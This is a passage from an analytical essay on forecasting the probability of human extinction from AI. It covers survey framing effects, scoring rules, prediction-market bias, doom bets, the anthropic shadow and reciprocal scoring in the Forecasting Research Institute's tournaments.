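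The two surveys can't separate these causes, because the second changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Its respondents may also have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One pointed to the format, since we mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another pointed to the examples and proposed an experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning (0.0003%). The other would answer in odds after seeing more common ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group's estimates fell sharply, the examples would be the cause.

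### Why neither number is the true belief

Most respondents probably had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was very unlikely, which the two formats turned into very different numbers. Respondents gave the lower answer after learning about rare events, but the odds of a lightning strike contain no information about AI. Someone who believed in a 5% risk of extinction, and had reasons for it, would have no cause to divide it by 750,000 on learning how rarely lightning kills. The higher answer is no more reliable, since it came from a scale on which 1% looks like almost nothing.

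Morris notes that some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%. A reader objected that people rarely think about events with a chance of 1 in 100 million, so they are more likely to overestimate such a chance as 0.001% than to underestimate a 0.001% chance as 0.000001%. On that view, forecasts already tend to overstate the danger, and the adjustment would overstate it further.

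### Whether forecasters in the tournament were less affected

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect had probably mattered less in the tournament because most experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much less it mattered. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller in the tournament and still matter, and imagined the new format cutting superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. Applied to the medians for extinction from AI by 2100, those cuts would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% into 1 in 333,000, making the experts the less worried group.

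When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts, so the evidence about them is indirect. In the institute's favour, superforecasters were willing to give tiny percentages. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, far below what someone who treated 1% as the lowest possible answer would give. But the organisers showed participants earlier experts' estimates where these existed, and those could have anchored their answers, as the lightning example did. Karger remembers an expert who based forecasts on Toby Ord's book, which puts existential risk from AI at about 10% over a century. A superforecaster dismissed this as one philosopher's opinion.

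Question wording affects experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey in the series that Grace and colleagues continued, used two versions of its prediction questions. In one, AI researchers gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a given year. In the other, they gave the year in which that probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Both versions measure the same curve of probability over time, but the researchers' answers depended on the version in every prediction question. Grace and colleagues kept both versions in 2023 and assigned them at random. Because these questions were about dates, the 2017 result is little evidence of how much wording would change experts' estimates of tiny probabilities.

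The institute has been looking for better methods. Morris describes plans to check whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. One method would ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it down. By the time of the interview, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. Some formats had produced more accurate forecasts among the first few hundred people, but Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. LEAP also tests framing, its team said in 2025 in reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, which criticised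 a question that respondents could misread.

Experiments like Atanasov's can use risks whose frequency is already known, so they don't have to wait for rare events. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate and made it more accurate, but lightning and stings are similar risks with years of records. Karger acknowledged that AI extinction has no such record. He suggested working up to it gradually, for instance by asking about lightning deaths fifty years from now, when the present rate would be a less reliable guide.

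### Checking a forecast of 0.1%

Researchers can also check low forecasts against later events, but they need a great many forecasts to do so. Suppose a forecaster gives each of *N* independent events a 0.1% chance. If she is right, *N*/1,000 will happen on average, and the chance that none does is 0.999^*N*. The table compares that chance with the chance of seeing none if the true probability of each event is 0.3% or 1%.

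| Questions | Expected events at 0.1% | Chance of none at 0.1% | Chance of none at 0.3% | Chance of none at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.04 | 96% | 89% | 68% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 5% | below 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | about 0.01% | practically zero |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term XPT questions had resolved by mid-2025, which is the number used in the first row. If a forecaster had given each of 38 events a 0.1% chance when the true chance was 1%, there would still have been a 68% chance that none of them happened.

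For forecasts of 0.1%, errors of a factor of ten start to show after a few hundred questions, but smaller errors take thousands. Researchers would need about 10,000 questions to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. With that many, an accurate forecaster would expect ten events but could easily see anywhere from 4 to 17. If the true chance were 0.2%, the average would be 20. The questions also have to be independent, so thousands of forecasts about the same pandemic wouldn't be a valid test. For forecasts of one in a million, the number of questions needed is a thousand times larger.

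A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) made a similar point in a reply to Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, and his co-authors. They wrote that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, which required questions that resolved quickly, and that it was never meant to assess extreme risks.

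Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated between 10% and 90% but writes 1% for anything she considers a long shot, whether the true probability is 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion. If she considered extinction a long shot, she would write 1% for that too, and her record on elections and exchange rates would hardly reveal the habit.

The Brier score gives a forecaster little incentive to correct a small probability, even one that is wrong by a large factor. If the true probability is *p* and she reports *q*, her expected score is worse by (*q* − *p*)² than if she had reported *p*. The penalty for reporting 75% when the truth is 70% is 0.0025. The penalty for reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% is 0.000081, about thirty times smaller, although the forecast is ten times too high. If she instead reports one in a million when the truth is 0.1%, her forecast is a thousand times too low, but the penalty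 is only about 0.000001.

Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On average, it penalizes the thousandfold error about as much as saying 75% when the correct probability is 70% (roughly 0.006 each, using natural logarithms). But the forecaster receives that penalty only in the one case in a thousand where the event happens. In the other 999, she scores very slightly better than someone who gave the correct 0.1%.

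## Why waiting for the outcome cannot settle who was right

Every scoring rule needs an outcome, and the XPT's question about extinction by 2100 may not have one for decades. Even then, a single outcome will do little to show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was nearer the truth. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to record the result or reward the people who predicted it. If humanity survives, that will fit a forecast of 3% almost as well as one of 0.38%.

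### Decades of waiting for a single trial

A forecaster who was 30 during the XPT will be 108 in 2100. The Metaculus user jzima put much the same question to the public in *Human extinction by 2100* (2017). The question closes on 2 January 2100, and the community's forecast is 1%. A $1,000 prize payable on that date would be worth about $28 today to someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, so money gives forecasters little incentive to think hard about the answer.

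Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that by the time questions about existential risk resolve, it may be too late to act on the answers. They also expect the delay to make the forecasts worse, because people who will wait ten or twenty years for feedback feel less accountable. Tetlock's earlier work suggests that people then rely more on their favourite theories. The XPT's results fit this pattern, since the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts only for distant dates, though they may simply have believed that the danger lies further off.

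Waiting would not end in a good test, because there is only one trial. All 169 participants were forecasting the same century, so recruiting more would not have added trials. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers summarise the sceptics' view that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about extreme risks, and that even then the evidence would come from one quirky run of history. We have avoided a third world war so far, but nobody can tell how much of that was luck.

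### What survival to 2100 would show

To compare two forecasts, divide the probability that one gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it. If humanity survives to 2100, the result for the superforecasters against the experts is

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

The evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 1.03 to 1. Someone undecided between the two groups would then be 50.7% confident that the superforecasters were right.

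Suppose she wants odds of 20 to 1 before she calls the question settled. The ratios from independent trials multiply, so she needs the *n* for which 1.027^*n* = 20, which is about 112. She would have to see 112 Earths all survive this century. Treating each year as a separate trial doesn't help, because a single year of survival favours the superforecasters by only about 1.0003 to 1, and 78 of those ratios multiply to the same 1.027.

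Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by 3 to 0.38, or 7.9 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use it.

The sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate were further apart, putting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20% respectively. If there is no catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1 in the sceptics' favour. It would still take 14 such trials, all without a catastrophe, to reach 20 to 1.

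Survival can favor a rival forecast over a forecast of *p* by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), and it reaches that maximum when the rival forecast was zero.

| Forecast of extinction by the deadline | Most that survival can count against it | Survivals needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 to 1 | 99 |
| 10% | 1.11 to 1 | 29 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 2 |
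| 95% | 20 to 1 | 1 |

Very high estimates with short deadlines are therefore the easiest to test. If someone gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2030, we will have strong evidence against that forecast in a little over three years if we survive. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% had a deadline of 2100, survival would favour the superforecasters over him by almost 10,000 to 1. Evan Hubinger's ">10%" is much harder to refute. Survival to September 2036 would count against him by at most 1.11 to 1 if he meant 10%, and by at most 2.5 to 1 if he meant 60%.

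Failed predictions by the most extreme pessimists are also weak evidence about anyone else's forecasts. Several forecasts of near-certain doom could expire and barely count against a forecast of 10% by 2100, though some readers may decide that the whole subject is discredited. Sceptics can never be publicly proved wrong about extinction, because nobody would be left to notice if it happened.

### Why honesty doesn't pay

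An ordinary tournament rewards people for reporting what they believe, but a question about extinction removes that incentive. Suppose the organisers turn the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, into a reward by subtracting it from 1. A forecaster believes that the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *q*. If humanity survives, she receives 1 − *q*². If it doesn't, her reward is worthless to her. She therefore expects

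(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²)

Her belief appears only in the first bracket, which her report can't change. The second bracket is largest when *q* = 0, so she does best by reporting zero whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 99%. If she believes 20%, for example, she earns on average 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 by reporting honestly and 0.8 by reporting zero.

Changing the scoring formula wouldn't fix this. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *p* but reports *q*, and survivors receive a reward *R*(*q*). Her expected reward is (1 − *p*)*R*(*q*), and the report that maximises it is the same for every *p* below 100%. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for very small probabilities, partly because it gives a forecaster who calls something impossible an infinite penalty if it happens, from which she can never recover. That penalty can't deter anyone from calling extinction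 impossible, because it would apply only after the forecaster had died.

A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking remark from Metaculus that the best strategy on extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest possible probability, and suspects that some people take such advice seriously. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains that the incentive to give low probabilities can have an effect even if nobody cheats deliberately. Forecasters who happen to give low answers may rise to the top of the rankings, and others may treat their own scores as honest feedback and learn to do the same.

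It is harder to say how much this incentive matters. Forecasters gain little by understating a small probability. One who believes 3% raises her expected reward by less than 0.001 by reporting zero, and most people would presumably rather help prevent extinction than win a few points. *The Extinction Tournament* raises the possibility that superforecasters, who are used to being scored, may have shifted towards lower estimates in the XPT, while experts answered with their reputations in mind. But most of the prize money was for other things, including forecasts of smaller, earlier disasters. The superforecasters were also far below the experts on the chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity, after which most forecasters could still collect a prize. So the incentive probably explains little of the gap between the groups.

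### Why prediction markets fail too

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A "Yes" contract on extinction is worth nothing even to a trader who is certain of doom, because she can't collect. A "No" contract pays in every future in which she can spend the money. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* points out that buying "No" is therefore a guaranteed profit. Traders who want money will push the price of "Yes" towards zero, however likely they think extinction is.

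The market price of "No" on extinction by 2100 may stay below a dollar for a reason unrelated to the risk of extinction. Someone who buys "No" for 97 cents earns 3 cents in 73 years, less than almost any savings account would pay. Karger and colleagues add that for ordinary questions that take months or years to resolve, asking people for probabilities tends to work better than running a market.

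The bias can also affect markets on other events. Suppose AI starts a war in 10% of possible futures, and the war kills everyone in half of those. Traders can collect only in the 95% of futures that people survive. War happens in 5 of those 95, so the price should settle near 5.3% instead of 10%. Markets on events that require survival have the opposite bias. If people reach Mars in 57% of all futures, the price should be 57/95, or 60%.

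The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy (letting betting markets guide policy), suggested that bettors trade tickets for places in refuges instead of money. A ticket would become more valuable as people grew more afraid of needing one, and it would be useful during the disaster itself. But according to *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, a bettor who sees the danger correctly still profits only if the disaster happens, so she loses if her warning persuades governments to prevent it. For AI, ticket prices would also mostly reflect disasters that a refuge could withstand.

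Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* lets traders bet on the judgment of a future panel. In 2100, experts are to estimate how likely survival had been from the start of 2024. A pessimist could win even if humanity survives, provided the panel concludes that it was lucky. But the traders would be forecasting an opinion, and people who have just lived through the century may find it hard to believe that humanity nearly went extinct.

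### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on doom can avoid the problem of collecting winnings after the disaster if the pessimist is paid at the start. Econlib (2012) described such a contract for people who predict several kinds of doom. The pessimist takes $1 now and repays it later with interest unless the disaster happens.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this type with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, which he describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if someone in control of an AI system deliberately uses it to end the world. They also agreed to ignore the possibility that an AI is deceiving everyone into thinking the world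 still exists.

Repaying double looks like a bet at even odds, with a break-even probability of 50%. But Caplan also has to wait thirteen years for his money, and might not get it. Let *r* be the yearly return above inflation that he could earn elsewhere, and *d* the chance that Yudkowsky fails to repay if the world survives. Caplan breaks even when

200 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13

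The table gives the highest probability of doom at which the bet would still be worth his while.

| Return elsewhere, above inflation | Repayment certain | 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 44% |
| 2% | 35% | 28% |
| 4% | 17% | 7.5% |
| 5.5% | none | none |

At 5.5% interest, $100 doubles in thirteen years without any bet, so Caplan regards the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. *Doom loans* makes the same point about a ten-year version, in which paying $100 now for $200 later is just a loan at 7.18% a year. If the pessimist could borrow from a bank at a lower rate, she should do that instead.

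It is even harder to infer Yudkowsky's probability from the stakes, because a dollar may not be worth the same to him in both years. If he expected to be richer in 2030, so that a dollar would matter half as much to him then, he could accept the terms without believing there was any risk. The sum is also small enough for publicity to matter more than profit.

Credit risk is hard to remove. A pessimist who takes the money presumably plans to spend it before the end, and may have nothing left to repay the optimist if the end doesn't come. The optimist could ask her to lock up the full repayment in advance, but then she would have $100 less to spend than if she had never bet.

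In a larger bet from 2024, a sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. In return, the pessimist agreed to pay him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if the pessimist or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The sceptic expected a 5% real return on his other investments and calculated that he would come out ahead if he received at least 60% of the repayment. The pessimist had no steady income and couldn't get a bank loan. He said he bet mainly to lower the risk by showing how seriously he took it, which is a good reason to bet but makes the odds hard to interpret.

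*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms as the first. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 2030. The money doubles in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year above inflation. With a 4% real return available elsewhere, the break-even probability of doom is at least 41%, compared with 17% for the 2017 bet. Interest distorts the odds less because it has less time to build up. But the bet still reveals little about the pessimist's estimate, because a loan, like the bet, has to be repaid only if the world survives. A pessimist who can borrow for the same period at less than 19% above inflation is better off with the loan, however likely they think doom is.

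Caplan also argues that if pessimists believed what they say, they would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claims to. This is a fair challenge to people who think doom is nearly certain and close, but a weak one to someone who puts the risk at 10–20%, since she would still have at least an 80% chance of having to live with the debt.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

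Anyone who looks back from 2100 will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the century was, because nobody would be there to look back if humanity had gone extinct. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented them from existing.

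Their example is a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one in a given period, and a 10% chance that humans survive it. If humans are still around afterwards, either there was no eruption (50%) or there was one and they survived it (5%). The chance that they will find an eruption in their past is

0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 9.1%

The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows with the deadliness of the eruption, and becomes infinite for an event that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of such events that rest on the historical record. They apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, no one would be here to find the crater, so the absence of one doesn't show that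 such asteroids are rare.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survival suggests that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. To see how, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, each eruption has a 10% chance of sparing humanity, and people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption.

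- The chance of surviving 11 periods is 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among planets that survive, a record of one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

The same result holds for a coin. If it lands heads once in 11 tosses, the evidence favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by 72 to 1. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and would have existed whatever happened here. She has the same evidence about eruptions as we do, so she should reach the same estimate, even though no selection effect applies to her.

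A version of Russian roulette shows that survival is evidence about the size of a risk. You pick one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. You now have reason to keep the same gun for a second round, because it is probably the safer one. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

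The shadow argument can be partly defended if the universe contains enough inhabited planets. Observers will then exist somewhere at our stage of history however high the risk, so their existence is not surprising. But this defense works only if we compare ourselves solely with observers at that stage, and it isn't clear why we should. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

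For P(doom), the dispute affects how much evidence survival to 2100 would provide. If we should treat our own existence as given, it would provide none. The ratio of 1.03 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters would become 1 to 1, and so would the 10,000 to 1 against Yampolskiy. Survival would then give him no reason to lower his estimate of 99.99%, which is hard to accept, and I think Thomas has the stronger argument. Even so, a reliable record of eruptions and asteroids is very little evidence about a technology that didn't exist during the period it covers.

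### When people survive but can't agree

After disempowerment, people would still be alive to judge a forecast and collect a prize, but they might not agree that it had happened. If AI systems ran most companies and drafted most laws in 2100, some people would say that humanity had lost control and others that it had delegated the work. Those systems might also influence the judges.

Permanent disempowerment is even harder to judge, because a judge in 2100 could find that humans had no power over their government, but not that they would never regain it. The Forecasting Research Institute's "unrecoverable collapse" has to last a million years, so it could not be confirmed by 2100 either. Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet avoids this problem by leaving out disempowerment. Caplan wins even if AI takes over, as long as it keeps some humans on the Earth's surface.

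Forecasts of losses of money or life short of extinction are easier to test because, as Harford notes, people can observe those losses. LEAP's experts put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the public put it at 35%. If the event happens, the evidence will favour the experts by 62/35, or 1.8 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the public by 65/38, or 1.7 to 1. Either result would distinguish between these forecasts better than survival to 2100 could distinguish between those of the XPT's two groups, and it would come fifty years sooner. Judges could count the deaths, though they might still disagree about whether AI caused a particular blackout or crash.

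## Scoring forecasters against one another

Organisers cannot use the outcome to reward a good forecast of extinction, but they can pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this with people who have strong track records. It lists among the method's precursors a 1936 thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes about a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A shrewd entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. Keynes was explaining how share prices can drift away from what companies are worth, so it is surprising that the same kind of contest has been proposed as a way to reach the truth.

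### Paying for closeness

The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone researches the same question and submits a forecast. The organisers then pay each person according to how close her forecast came to the other team's median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The five members of the second team answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. Each member of the first team gets $100 minus a penalty, which is $1 times the square of the difference in percentage points between their answer and 3%.

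| First team's forecasts | Gap, in percentage points | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | $93.75 |
| 1% | 2 | $96 |
| 2% | 1 | $99 |
| 4% | 1 | $99 |
| 10% | 7 | $51 |

The organisers pay the second team more the closer it comes to the first team's median of 2%. They use medians so that one extreme answer, such as the second team's 20%, can't move the target much.

Forecasters can be paid without waiting until 2100. But this payment rule has the same weakness as the Brier score for very small probabilities. If the other team's median were 0.1%, a forecaster who answered one in a million would lose only a cent.

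### Why anyone would try to be right

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match. If all three write 0, none of them has a reason to switch, because anyone who did would lose the prize. The same is true if all three write 100 million.

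The lazy arrangements fail if Anna always does the work and the others know that someone in the group does, because Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching the careful answer. The argument also assumes that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, and that the prize is worth the effort.

However, one diligent person is enough only because the prize requires all the answers to match. If the prize depends on team medians instead, she has almost no influence. When eleven members of a team of twelve write 0, the median is 0 whatever the twelfth writes, and the other team does best by writing 0 too. So in practice, forecasters must believe that most people on the other team are trying. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if many entrants are poor forecasters, the good ones will predict the poor answer and everybody will converge on it. This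 is why the designers want superforecasters, who know one another's reputations.

In a second model, forecasters care about both the prize and the truth. Each does best by submitting a weighted average:

report = (*a* × her own best estimate + *b* × the average she expects from others) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* is how much she cares about the prize. Suppose her research leads her to estimate 4%. If she thinks everyone else's research is unbiased, 4% is also her best guess at their average, so she reports 4%. If she expects the others to average 2% because they are complacent, and *a* and *b* are equal, she reports 3%. A bigger prize would make her report less honest. If it raised *b* to three times *a*, she would report 2.5%.

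### Trying it on oil prices and earthquakes

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from Prolific to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the actual outcomes, and another by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, so accuracy didn't affect their chances of winning. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

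The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower numbers are better. The first measure uses only people's middle estimates, and the second also uses the high and low ends of their ranges.

| Group | Middle estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
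| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, predicting superforecasters produced about 95% of the improvement that ordinary scoring did. On the second it produced about two thirds, a statistically significant shortfall. This is a good result for the method, but the conditions were favorable. The superforecasters were themselves competing to match the outcomes, so people who predicted them were indirectly predicting the outcomes. On extinction by 2100, both sides would be predicting people whose forecasts will never be scored against an outcome.

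A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies against COVID-19 would save, from mask mandates to a $20 billion vaccine prize. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that governments didn't adopt. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

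The teams also forecast the actual death toll, which could be checked against the outcome. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they gave a median of about 110,000 and only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2020, and ordinary scoring might not have produced better forecasts. Still, the teams' close agreement on policies is little reason to trust their figures.

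Forecasters can agree because they have read the same sources. Astral Codex Ten compared the policy rankings with what seemed the best published study and found them broadly similar, but did not treat this as strong evidence, because the forecasters could have found the study and copied it. Two teams forecasting AI risk could likewise settle on a well-known estimate, such as Toby Ord's 10%, without either having examined the reasons for it.

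After the COVID study, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, while seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that they thought their own team's median would predict the other team's median well, even if it was wrong.

### Good guessers and low risk estimates in the XPT

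The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030, but in a different form. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only the predictions counted towards the reciprocal score. A participant could therefore honestly put extinction at 20% and predict a superforecaster median of 0.4% without lowering her score. The disadvantage is that working out whether 20% was right didn't directly raise her score either.

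The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk it asked about. The table compares the median forecasts for AI by 2100 from the best-scoring fifth of each group with those from the whole group.

| Group | Catastrophe, everyone | Catastrophe, top fifth | Extinction, everyone | Extinction, top fifth |
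|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Domain experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting the world, the lower numbers deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence of this for short-range questions but no conclusive evidence for long-range ones. The expert figures also come from very few people. The top fifth of AI experts was five people, so the 0.24% is one person's forecast.

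The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and Hadshar acknowledges that this familiarity could explain their scores.

The link between good guessing and low estimates may also be explained by who was in the tournament, regardless of who was right about AI. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That mistake would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI. If the organisers had instead recruited the AI safety leaders from the February 2026 summit, whose median estimate was 25% for extinction or disempowerment, a sceptic who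 gave 1% and assumed that most people agreed would have scored badly, and the best guessers might well have been people with high estimates.

### When everyone is wrong together

Suppose the evidence, properly understood, supports a 10% risk, but both teams have overlooked something and have medians of 1%. Under the payment rule above, a forecaster who finds the oversight and reports 10% receives $19. If she reports 1% instead, she receives the full $100. She could try to persuade her own team, but her pay depends on the other team, and she can't communicate with them.

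Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. This reasoning does not extend to information that outsiders cannot find, such as an unpublished test result seen by an employee of an AI company. To maximise her winnings, the employee would have to forecast as though she had never seen the result.

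Scoring forecasters against one another also makes cheating easier. Two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research, which wouldn't help them in a weather contest, where forecasts are scored against the actual weather. The designers propose keeping the teams anonymous, adding more teams, watching how people reason, and having judges grade written explanations to discourage laziness. These precautions make it harder to win without thinking, but they can't correct an error that careful people share.

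Karger and colleagues defend scoring forecasters against one another on the grounds that, for distant questions, there is often no other incentive. In their 2022 report on existential risk, they call such scores a "silver standard", to be used cautiously alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They want forecasters to accompany every distant forecast with a prediction of the other team's median. Someone forecasting the job market of 2040 could then learn the next day how close she came to the other team's median, but not whether her forecast was accurate. Karger and colleagues would trust the scores only where they reduced noise or bias, or helped to predict things that researchers can check.

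The 2021 experiment partly supports this reply. People paid for matching superforecasters spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group, and they were more accurate. People who answer a P(doom) survey that pays nothing for accuracy are like the control group. Reciprocal scoring should improve on such a survey wherever more research leads to a better answer. Whether it does for extinction is less clear, since four months of research and argument barely changed either side's forecasts in the XPT.

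Scores of this kind can also help organisers choose forecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which took the original Good Judgment Project nine months. Comparing forecasters with one another gives a faster first impression of their skill, which organisers can correct once outcomes are known.

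### A vote share reported as a probability

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute mistook a prediction about its panel's future opinion for a prediction about AI progress. In its LEAP survey, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

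A pseudonymous critic, titotal, explained why the two differ. To adapt one of his examples, suppose Ines thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects some disagreement about what counts as rapid, so she predicts that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her correct answer to the survey is therefore 36%, although she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would have to think rapid progress only about 4% likely. Another person could answer 23% while being certain that progress will be slow, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The expected share is guaranteed to match the forecaster's probability only if the forecaster expects the whole panel to get it right.

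The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so Ines should give the average, 36%. If it used the distance between her answer and the result, she should give 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, and that asking about the panel's verdict gives the organisers something they can score. He also argued that a panellist who will call any progress rapid can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error concerned one question out of 18, but thought that question was among the most important.

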